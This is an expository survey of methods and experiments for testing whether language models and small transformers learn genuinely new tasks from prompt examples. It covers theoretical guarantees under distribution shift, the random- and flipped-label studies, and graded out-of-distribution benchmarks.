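In PAC verification, the buyer has labelled cases from the setting where the system will work. Often an evaluator has only unlabelled inputs from that setting, along with labelled cases from another source. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that receive both and return either a rule or a refusal. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule the algorithm returns must have an error rate of at most ε on the new inputs. The algorithm must also return a rule with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones. Without this second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by always refusing.

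One method measures how often new inputs fall where the surviving rules disagree. Suppose the labelled cases show doubling for all the numbers from 1 to 9, and the possible rules are doubling everywhere or doubling below some cut-off. All the surviving rules agree below 10, so the algorithm can count the share of new inputs that are 10 or above without finding out which rule is right. If that share is safely below ε, any surviving rule is accurate enough; otherwise the algorithm refuses.

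Another method computes the average of each input feature, of each product of two features, and so on up to products of a chosen size. It refuses if these averages differ noticeably between the old and new inputs. If they match, any polynomial of limited degree has nearly the same average on both. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so two that nearly agree on the old inputs will nearly agree on the new ones. The method works for rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate closely from above and below, including small decision trees.

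The method for decision trees assumes the training inputs are uniformly random bits, and most of the other methods assume they follow a normal distribution. For some other classes of rule, Klivans and colleagues proved that any algorithm of this kind takes time exponential in the number of features, even though ordinary learning is much faster.

A more serious limitation is that the algorithm isn't given the right answers for the new inputs. The guarantee of ε assumes that one rule in the class is right about both the old cases and the new. If no rule is, the guaranteed error rate rises to ε plus a multiple of λ, where λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single rule achieves. Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a term of this kind. λ can't be determined from unlabelled inputs. If a company moves refund complaints to a different department,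 the right answers change but the complaints look the same as before, so nothing in them would make the algorithm refuse.

### Learning from many tasks

A few-shot learner also relies on what it learned from earlier tasks. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, modelled this by assuming that tasks come at random from an *environment*, a probability distribution over related tasks. The learner practises on n of them and looks for a set of features that suits them all. It then uses these features to learn a new task from fewer examples. For features computed by a neural network, the bounds have the form

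practice tasks: O(b), examples per task: O(a + b/n),

where a is the number of examples that a task would need if the right features were already known, b measures the complexity of the possible sets of features, and O means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose a is 10 and b is 1,000, and ignore the constants. A task learned alone needs 1,010 examples. With 100 tasks, 20 examples of each are enough to do well on those 100 tasks. To guarantee that the features also suit new tasks, the learner needs about 1,000 tasks, with 11 examples of each. More examples of the same 100 tasks would not make up for the missing tasks, just as more problems from the same templates added little precision in Qiu's experiment. The bound never falls below a, which is 10 here, however many tasks the learner has practised on, so five demonstrations of a new task would not be enough for a guarantee.

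Baxter describes an experiment in which researchers trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. Those characters plausibly belong to one environment. The theory's guarantees don't cover tasks from a different one.

### Large pretrained models

None of these results yields a useful guarantee for a large language model that has just read five demonstrations. A spreadsheet tool's language defines the possible rules, but nobody has a comparable description of the rules a prompt can make a language model follow. An evaluator could instead use the class of everything the network could compute with some setting of its weights. For a standard network with ten billion weights, d is then at least roughly ten billion. With ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, even the lower bound for verification is 40 million labelled cases. These bounds cover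 the worst possible distribution, so they don't predict that the model will fail.

The other assumptions also fail, because prompts don't follow a normal distribution and pretraining text isn't a random sample of labelled tasks. An evaluator therefore can't determine n in Baxter's formula, or whether a user's task comes from the same environment. One workaround is to have the language model write a program in a restricted language, because distinguishing inputs then work as they do for spreadsheets.

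Researchers have tried to adapt the theory to models that users can't inspect. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses exchanges between a prover and a verifier to check code with large language models. Because the verifier is itself a trained network, researchers have to test its reliability experimentally. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers how to judge an opaque model without knowing how its developer trained it.

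Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, designed certificates that every user can check on their own data. The certificates are for learning algorithms that work by computing averages over the data, as gradient descent does to find which small change to the weights would most reduce the average error. The choice of each average can depend on earlier results, which makes it easy to overfit the sample. The best known methods need roughly √k/τ² cases to estimate k such averages to within τ.

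The developer publishes the learned rule together with the answers to all k questions. A user reruns the algorithm with these answers, which fixes the full list of questions before the user's own data come in. The user can then check all the answers at once with only about log(k)/τ² cases. For a million questions, the natural logarithm of k is about 14, while √k is 1,000. If every answer holds on the user's data, the algorithm could have produced the same rule from that data, so the algorithm's usual guarantee applies. Nobody has to assume anything about how the developer's data differ from the user's, because the check fails if the difference affects the answers.

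This reduces the data needed, but the user still has to repeat roughly the whole computation. Gradient descent on a model with a billion weights requires a billion averages at every step, and the certificate has to list them all. Ngo and Kim also proved, for a broad family of such protocols, that the number of questions needed to verify a near-best rule can grow exponentially with √d. Their certificate can guarantee only what the algorithm guarantees, and nobody has proved that training a large language model finds a near-best rule. Even if someone did, the certificate would cover only the model after pretraining, before it processed the user's demonstrations.

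## Small models trained on task families the researchers control

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one already learned in training. Without access to a large language model's training data, an evaluator often can't tell which the model is doing. Researchers can tell if they train a small model from scratch on tasks they generate themselves, because they then know exactly which tasks are new to it. If the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate how well the best possible learner would do. Most of these small models are *transformers*, the type of neural network behind current language models.

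### Learning a linear function from a prompt

Most of this work follows a set-up from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each task is a linear function of 20 numbers, w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, and the coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ define the task. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw 20 coefficients at random from a normal distribution.
2. Draw a series of inputs, each a list of 20 random numbers, and calculate the right output for each.
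3. Feed the input–output pairs to the transformer in sequence, so that it predicts each output from the pairs before it.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

During the test, the weights stay fixed. The prompt contains k input–output pairs from a new function and one more input, the query, whose output the transformer has to predict.

Least squares, the natural comparison, picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the examples. Without noise, it makes no errors after 20 examples, which give 20 equations for 20 unknowns. Garg and colleagues' 9.5-million-parameter transformer came close. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory of the 32 million random functions it trained on can't explain this, because even the best match among them would give an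 error of about 0.2 on a new function.

The transformer does not always behave like least squares. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, while least squares works equally well at any scale. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports a clearer difference. A transformer trained on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space failed on inputs from the whole space, where least squares works well. The reverse change is much easier. Garg and colleagues' transformer was trained on the whole space and did well on prompts from a 10-dimensional subspace.

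Transformers are also less precise than simple algorithms. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵ even when the examples fully determined the answer, while simple algorithms' error was nine orders of magnitude lower. An evaluator who compared only average errors on familiar inputs, to two decimal places, would miss both differences.

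### The task-diversity threshold

Garg and colleagues drew a new function for every training prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many different functions a transformer must be trained on before it can learn new ones. They drew a fixed set of functions with eight coefficients each and reused it throughout training, with fresh inputs and some random noise in the outputs. They then compared the transformer with two calculated extremes.

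One extreme is a learner that knows the list of training functions and nothing else. It predicts with a weighted average of them, in which each function's weight is proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²),

where E is the function's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the list contained only 2x and 10x, this learner would treat examples of 3x as noisy examples of 2x. The other extreme is ridge regression, a variant of least squares that allows for noise and is optimal when any set of coefficients can turn up.

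With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like a learner given the list of those functions. It did very well on them and badly on new ones. With more functions, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training for longer on the same functions. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) functions, longer training brought the transformer closer to the learner with the list. With more than 2¹⁵ (32,768), it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though using the list would still have given a lower training error.

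Below the threshold, more data about the same tasks makes the model worse at new tasks. A test on the training tasks would not reveal this, even if every input were new, because the learner with the list is the best possible learner on those tasks. It would outscore ridge regression on them even though it cannot learn any other task.

The threshold varies with the task, the model and the training method, so evaluators cannot apply one value everywhere. It rose to about 2¹⁶ for functions with 32 coefficients, and it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller transformer. Penalising large weights in training also lowered it. The modest rise with the number of coefficients is encouraging, because the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. But the new functions in these tests came from the same normal distribution as the training functions, so the results apply only to new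 functions from a familiar family.

### Functions from outside the training range

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on two families of functions at once. In one experiment, half the functions used all 20 coefficients and half used only two. The transformer identified the kind of function from the examples, and did about as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone.

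A transformer trained on straight lines and cosine waves could continue either, but it did much worse on functions that belonged to neither family. Its predictions became erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave, if both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves whose frequencies were far from those in training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, looked at what a transformer does in such cases. They trained GPT-2 models (a design OpenAI published in 2019) from scratch, each on one of three families with 20-number inputs:

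- linear functions
- quadratic functions, which square each input before multiplying it by its coefficient
- small two-layer neural networks with random weights.

The researchers tested every model on all three families, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Each model's error was close to zero on its own family. On the other two, given enough examples, its error approached that of an ordinary model from its training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. A transformer trained on linear functions therefore responded to a quadratic function with roughly the best linear fit. This fit can be useless. For example, when inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, the best fit of the form wx to the curve x² has w = 0, and more examples will not improve it.

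The pattern of errors supports this reading. On unfamiliar families, the models trained on linear and quadratic functions did worst with exactly 20 examples. Least-squares fitting has the same weakness when there are as many examples as coefficients, because it then fits every example perfectly, including whatever the family can't express. Hill and colleagues' results still count against the claim that the transformer runs least squares. Wang and colleagues changed the function but kept the inputs familiar, and on familiar inputs the transformer and least squares are hard to distinguish. It is safer to say that the transformer picks a function from its training range.

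Training a transformer on a wider range of tasks gives it more to select from. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three families and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic ones. On each new family, it did about as well as the best single-family model for that family. They proved that, for an idealised learner, a prompt shifts weight towards training tasks that have low error on the prompt's examples and inputs similar to the prompt's.

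A task family's name doesn't reliably show whether the family is within a model's range. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer only on functions computed by two-layer networks, and it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. Two-layer networks can imitate linear functions, so this family was within the transformer's range even though it seemed new.

Language models can also classify reviews when the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", which makes a familiar task look new. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version in which the model had to calculate a linear score and then copy the label from an example with a similar score. Models trained with many different labels could handle labels they had not seen in training. When the score was quadratic, a greater variety of labels did not help. Renaming the labels therefore tests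 whether a system can copy labels from the prompt, but provides little evidence about whether it can learn a new rule.

### When learning extends further

The limits are not always so tight. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions with ten coefficients, scaled so that each function is a point on a sphere. They trained 12 transformers, each on functions within a certain angle of a fixed pole, from 15° to 180°. They tested each one on functions from narrow bands all the way to the opposite side.

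Transformers trained on less than about 120° did well only on the part of the sphere they had trained on, although some were better than chance beyond it. Those trained on more than that did about equally well everywhere on the sphere. The change came at about the same angle with 2, 3 or 10 layers, and moved to about 135° when the researchers added noise. Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in classification and in small nonlinear problems. An ideal statistical learner that knew the training region would never predict with a function outside it, so these transformers generalised because they did not make full use of their training data.

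The transformer extended its ability to less of the sphere than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of the pole already covers about 94% of the surface, so the transformer extended its ability to the last 6%. In three dimensions, where the change came at a similar angle, that region covers 75%.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions from 4 to 2,048. With too few functions, the transformer failed on new ones even inside the training region. With many functions from a narrow region, it succeeded only within that region. It succeeded everywhere only when the functions were both numerous and widely spread. Counting training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues did, is therefore not enough to predict how far learning will extend.

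Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer with a single layer. Suppose the coefficients of every training task lie in a subspace with r dimensions, and a test task lies in another subspace at an angle θ to it. With very long prompts, the expected squared error is

r sin²θ + σ².

After training, the model projects every task onto the training subspace. It keeps the part of the task that lies along the subspace and discards the part at right angles, which is proportional to sin θ. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and rises to 5 at 90°, where the model does no better than always answering 0.

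The result changes if the training tasks come from two such subspaces at right angles. The model can then learn tasks at any angle in between, although no training task mixes the two subspaces. Its error approaches the noise level as prompts get longer. Kwon and colleagues also observed both patterns in a small GPT-2 model. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks that were each a multiple of cos πx, cos 2πx or cos 3πx, and it could then learn mixtures of all three.

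This seems to conflict with the failure on sums of lines and waves. One difference is that Yadlowsky and colleagues' waves could have any frequency, so the model could not build every function from the same few components. Kwon and colleagues suggest that many reported successes on new tasks involve combinations of training tasks. But a transformer can fail on a new task even when it is a combination of training tasks. The functions within 15° of Goddard and colleagues' pole can be combined to make any linear function of ten inputs, yet the transformer trained on them failed elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues' proof covers a simpler network and training tasks spread evenly around zero, whereas Goddard and colleagues' training functions all point in nearly the same direction.

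### Shortcuts in the training tasks

A training range can also include an unintended rule. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to tell waterbirds from landbirds using labelled examples in the prompt (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*). The background matched the bird in 90% of the examples of each class, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The researchers then tested the transformers on pictures in which background and bird were unrelated.

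The usual training method failed in two ways. Since every prompt posed the same task, the transformer memorised it and ignored the examples. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 examples as with 2. It also relied on the background, which usually gave the right answer for the training queries because they came from the same pictures as the examples.

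To counter the memorisation, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the 768 numbers representing each picture, with a different shuffle for every prompt. The transformer then had to work out from the examples what each position meant. To discourage it from using the background, they chose training queries in which the background and the bird were unrelated, but kept the correlation in the examples. With the original pictures, shuffling alone gave most of the benefit, because the vision model that produced the numbers recorded birds much more clearly than backgrounds. When the researchers strengthened the background signal, the choice of queries made a large difference.

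The improved transformer matched or beat standard methods designed to resist such shortcuts, but only on this task. It could learn other tasks that had no misleading feature but failed on those that did. Training on many artificial tasks with different misleading features fixed this failure for new tasks generated in a similar way. On tasks from other sources, success depended on how strong the misleading feature was.

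### What carries over to large models

Because the researchers control the training data, they can refute a general claim with a single small model. Garg and colleagues' transformer, for example, shows that near-perfect scores on new tasks do not guarantee that a system will handle larger inputs. The bird experiments also suggest a check for any few-shot learner. If accuracy stays the same when the evaluator adds or removes demonstrations, the system is probably not learning the task from them.

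A failure in a small model is much weaker evidence about a large one. The thresholds varied with the model, the noise and the kind of task. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Wang and colleagues found in a preprint that the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 scored near chance on a random linear rule, but they acknowledged that their results might not apply to the largest models of the time.

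Systems have since become far more capable. The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found it before. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the model was not inferring a rule from a handful of examples. The proof may also combine familiar methods in a new way. But large systems can evidently achieve a great deal by combining familiar components, and experiments on small transformers can't establish the limits of that approach.

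## Whether examples in a prompt teach a language model anything new

A language model that sorts film reviews correctly after reading 16 labelled examples could be doing *task learning* or *task recognition*. In task learning, it works out from the examples how the inputs relate to the answers. In task recognition, it can already judge reviews, and the examples only show which task the user wants. The difference matters to a company that routes complaints by its own private rules, because no model can recognise rules that were not in its training data.

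### How recognition can look like learning

Accuracy can rise with the number of examples even if the model learns nothing new, because the examples may only help it recognize which familiar task is meant. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both "capital" and "largest city" fit these pairs. If the prompt instead pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only "largest city" fits.

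One common theory treats the model as though it had a list of tasks from its training and weighed them by Bayes' rule. After N demonstrations, the weight of task t is proportional to

π(t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t),

where π(t) is the task's weight before any demonstrations and each p is the probability of that input–answer pair if t is the task. Suppose "capital" starts with 20 times the weight of "largest city", and a pair that breaks a rule is 100 times less probable under that rule. Japan → Tokyo leaves the ratio at 20 to 1. Australia → Sydney then changes it to 1 to 5, and Turkey → Istanbul to 1 to 500. The model's answer for the USA switches from Washington to New York, although the examples taught it nothing about American cities.

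Under this theory, the error shrinks roughly as e^(−αN), where α depends on the rival task hardest to distinguish from the right one. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a similar result for models whose training text is a mixture of tasks, and concluded that such models mostly identify tasks rather than learn them. A task with π(t) = 0 keeps zero weight no matter how many demonstrations follow. The theory may not hold for real networks, though, since small transformers trained on enough functions did learn functions they were not trained on.

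### The argument over random labels

If demonstrations teach a model how inputs relate to answers, demonstrations with wrong answers should make it perform much worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to find the label that made the text most probable. The tests covered 26 datasets, but only six for the largest models, and prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations.

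Replacing every label in the demonstrations with a random one lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still generally did better than with no demonstrations. Other changes had larger effects. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when the demonstrations were built from unrelated text, and by 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words and the model predicted labels directly. Removing the pairing of inputs with labels nearly eliminated the benefit of the demonstrations.

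Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels, but did if it includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. They also warned that in-context learning might fail on tasks whose input–label relation the model had not already learned in training.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences. They varied the percentage of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy. In their own set-up, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, so it would fall by about 31 points if the labels went from all correct to all wrong. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J fell by about 80 points. Random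 labels are a milder test than wrong ones, because in a two-way task half of them are right by chance. On most of the datasets where labels hardly mattered, the models did little better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Yoo and colleagues also proposed a ratio that any evaluator can calculate:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

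If a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 74% with randomly labeled ones and 80% with correctly labeled ones, the correct labels account for 6 of the 30 percentage points gained, a ratio of 0.2.

Accuracy can miss changes in a model's confidence. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth therefore measured the probability that Llama and Falcon models gave to the right answer in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its average log-probability fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right answer fell by about 40%. A model whose confidence falls from 95% to 57% still gives the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Random labels also did more harm with more examples and in larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly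 used 16 examples and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

These models are now outdated, but the two sides' results are compatible. On familiar tasks, much of the benefit of demonstrations came from showing the format and the possible answers. Correct labels also helped, especially in larger models.

### Controls that take away prior knowledge

Random labels are a weak control because a model that knows the task can ignore them. Other controls make prior knowledge misleading or useless. Take the task of telling good reviews from bad ones, with answers scored against the true labels, except that "foo" and "bar" count as right when they match the prompt's code. Two idealised systems would score as follows:

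| Labels in the demonstrations | System that uses only prior knowledge | System that uses only the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | near 100% | near 100% |
| Random | near 100% | about 50% |
| Flipped, with "positive" for bad reviews | near 100% | near 0% |
| Arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar" | about 50% | near 100% |

An ordinary few-shot test uses correct labels, and that is the only row in which the two systems get the same score.

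In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied the last two controls to five model families from OpenAI and Google, with 16 demonstrations per class. When they flipped all the labels, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM further trained on written instructions did not fall below chance.

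That further training helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar", raising the smallest PaLM model's score by 9.6 points. A model that fails with flipped labels may therefore still be able to learn from examples whose labels have no meaning of their own, and an evaluator who used only flipped labels would underrate it.

Examples in a prompt can fail to override a model's prior knowledge. Kossen and colleagues found that performance levelled off when the labels went against a model's preferences from training, and that extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same limit in small models, where even hundreds of examples may not be enough, and suggests fine-tuning as one way around it.

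Even so, the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggested that a model can pass the arbitrary-label test by learning only new names for categories it already knows.

In a stricter control, the distinction itself is new to the model. Kossen and colleagues built a dataset from private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked Llama 2 models who had written each one. The models may have had a general idea of how writing styles differ, but they can't have known how these two people wrote to each other. They still did significantly better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence that language models can learn something new from a prompt. How they do it is less clear. *Illusion or Algorithm?*, by Niu, Dutta and colleagues, describes a continuing dispute between researchers who attribute the ability to memorised data and others who think the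 models have developed a symbolic algorithm.

Evaluators who have no private messages to test with can generate random strings instead. The ICLEval benchmark replaces facts with *hash strings*, meaningless sequences of characters, so that a model can get the answer only from the prompt. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used the benchmark's 12 tasks, which comprise 2,040 test cases with 3 to 31 demonstrations each. Some tasks require exact copying, and others require inferring a rule about format, order or counts. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 92% on looking up entries in a dictionary of hash strings, but only 17% on a task called Format Check. Llama 3.1-8B scored 87% and 7% on the same two tasks.

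Hash strings remove the facts a model might already know, but not the procedures. Looking up an entry in a list is a familiar operation whatever the entries are, so the 92% shows that the model used the prompt's contents but is little evidence of whether it could learn an unfamiliar operation. A low score, in turn, can understate what a model can do with the examples it is given. Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model to make the demonstrated answers more probable. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on Format Check from 17% to 36%, with the same demonstrations and the same weights.

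### Formal tasks with up to 100 examples

In the largest of these experiments, De Wynter (2025, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks about artificial strings, graphs and mazes. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Eight tasks required a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros, whether one sequence of symbols was another in reverse, or whether a list of moves led out of a maze. In the ninth, the model had to give the final balance in a vending machine. De Wynter mislabelled about 5% of the cases at random, so even a system that had learned the true rule would score about 95%.

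Examples clearly helped. On one maze task, the models averaged 9% with two examples and no instructions, and 77% with 100 examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 9% score must be largely due to answers in an unusable format, which counted as wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from learning how to reply, which is learning in the broader sense that Min and colleagues described.

In another experiment, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. With enough examples, the models were almost as accurate as they were with real instructions, so they must have been getting most of what they needed from the examples. They also needed their earlier training. A small language model with random weights got every answer wrong in the five tasks de Wynter tried, however many examples it received.

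Accuracy varied widely between tasks, with a best average across models of 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 61% for reversal and 16% for the vending-machine balance. Both solving a maze and finding the pattern can be done by a machine with a fixed, finite memory, so they are equally simple in formal terms, yet their best averages differed by 31 points. On seven of the nine tasks, accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests provide. Simpler learning methods sometimes did better. A small neural network reached 95% on counting zeros, while the language models' best average was 80%, but the network was trained on 2,000 examples.

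De Wynter also measured what happens when test cases stop resembling the examples in the prompt. Random generators produced the cases. For the tests, de Wynter changed the generators' probabilities in four steps, by up to 0.85, but kept the examples the same. In some tasks the inputs also became longer. For reversal, their average length grew from 86 characters to 567.

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points per step. It fell by 0.4 points with prompts that contained only examples, and by 1.4 with *chain-of-thought* prompts, which have the model write out its intermediate reasoning. With chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.7 points per step, or about 11 over the whole range. These averages probably understate the problem, because they include combinations of task and prompt on which the models were already failing.

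De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not robust. The uneven scores on related tasks support this better than the average decline, which was small for most prompts. The four models are old by 2026 standards, and the experiments left out reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps by default. De Wynter expected these models to score higher but still have trouble with shifted inputs.

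### When the demonstrations are ambiguous

A low score can also be the fault of the demonstrations. Tong and colleagues asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Some prompts used *identifying* demonstrations, with a distinctive national or traditional sport for each country. Others used *ambiguous* ones, with sports that several rules could explain. With eight demonstrations, the results on the same test set were:

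| Model | Ambiguous | Identifying |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2% | 60.2% |

Better demonstrations added about 40 points, while using a model nearly eight times as large added only about 4. An evaluator who used the ambiguous set would have badly underrated both models, and some of their "wrong" answers may have been right under another rule that fitted the examples. But the 40-point gain is not evidence of task learning, because no list of other countries' sports can teach a model the sport of a new country. The models must have known the answers already.

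Demonstrations can also overcome a misleading instruction if the instruction is consistent. Tong and colleagues gave the larger model addition problems written with "×" instead of "+". The probabilities of the right digits were unstable at first but settled as the number of examples grew towards 50. When each example used a different wrong sign, the probabilities stayed erratic. The experiment tested only one sum, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it thoroughly.

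For tasks absent from training, Tong and colleagues suggest breaking the task into familiar steps. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition, then had it add seven-digit numbers by following a fixed plan. A plan made of operations the model had practised gave steadier results than a plan that required seven-digit additions, and the second plan did worse than having the model answer directly. In their theory, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, so ten steps with 2% error each could produce a total error of up to 20%. The researchers supplied the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have found them from examples.

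### Putting the rule into words

One way to find out what a model has taken from its examples is to make it write the rule down. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrategyBench*, had one model read three examples and write a general strategy. A second model then received the strategy and a new question, but not the examples, so anything it gained from them had to come through the written text. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote the strategies and Qwen3-4B applied them. The percentages of correct answers included:

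| Type of task | Examples, direct answer | Strategy, direct answer | Examples, step-by-step reasoning | Strategy, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Logic | 11.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| Language | 4.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Induction | 0.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 40.9 |

A strategy combined with step-by-step reasoning did best on all four. On numerical tasks, a strategy without such reasoning did less than half as well as the raw examples, perhaps because knowing the method doesn't help much if the model can't write out the calculation.

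The model may not have learned the strategies from the examples. Tan and colleagues took their tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection older than the Qwen3 models, so three examples may have been enough for the model to recognise a task and recall a method. Good writing is also an unreliable sign that a strategy is useful. The larger Qwen3-14B wrote the strategies that scored best on the benchmark's measures of conciseness and format, but those from Qwen3-8B often led to more correct answers.

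### Examples can teach the wrong rule

Changing the labels or removing familiar facts shows how much the examples contribute to a system's answers, but not which rule the system learned from them. Suppose that all the billing complaints in a prompt mention a sum of money and none of the other complaints do. To exclude prior knowledge, the evaluator labels the billing complaints "foo" and the others "bar". A system that answers "foo" whenever it finds a sum of money has learned this from the prompt, and it will pass every control in this section. If the evaluator flips the labels, the system's answers flip too, and with random labels its accuracy drops to chance. It will also score well on new complaints as long as only the billing complaints mention money. To expose the shortcut, the evaluator needs a complaint that mentions money but isn't about billing, such as a customer asking when a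 $40 parcel will arrive.

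## Tests at increasing distance from the examples

Suppose a system has learned to route complaints to the right department from a few examples, all written in English to one shop. The next complaint might be about an unfamiliar product, be written in Spanish, or come from a hospital patient. All three are out-of-distribution, but the system may handle two and fail on the third. A single out-of-distribution score averages over such cases, so it depends on how many of each the evaluator included. Guarantees about shifted inputs depend on assumptions about what has changed, so the evaluator usually has to test which changes a system can handle.

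A graded test starts from one of the examples and moves away from it in steps. Each step removes something the test case shared with the example, and the evaluator looks for the step at which performance falls.

### One programming problem at five distances

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a test of this kind from 64 competitive programming problems. One problem is about a maze two cells high and n cells long, in which cells keep turning into lava and back. After each change, the program must report whether a path still leads from one corner to the opposite one. The test has five levels:

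1. **Exact recall:** the maze problem again, solved in Python like the example.
2. **New language:** the same problem, solved in C++.
3. **New story:** a trolley has to cross a pair of railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The original solution still works.
4. **Same family:** a different problem that needs a broadly similar kind of algorithm, such as finding the fewest buses between two cities.
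5. **Unrelated:** another recent problem, chosen without regard to the first.

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. To check them, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro solve each one without seeing the original, then ran its solution on the original problem's tests.

They then used the 64 solved problems to teach Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three ways. For prompting, they placed one solved problem before the test problem. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the reference solutions. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own programs, and training made the ones that passed all the tests more likely.

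Longer training tends to improve both recall of the examples and performance on new problems, so one method can seem to generalise better merely because it trained for longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and compared copies with equal scores on exact recall. Prompting has no training to stop early, so its recall score is whatever the example produces. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed every test, with both trained models at about 60% recall:

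| Method | Exact recall | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Prompting with the paired example | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |

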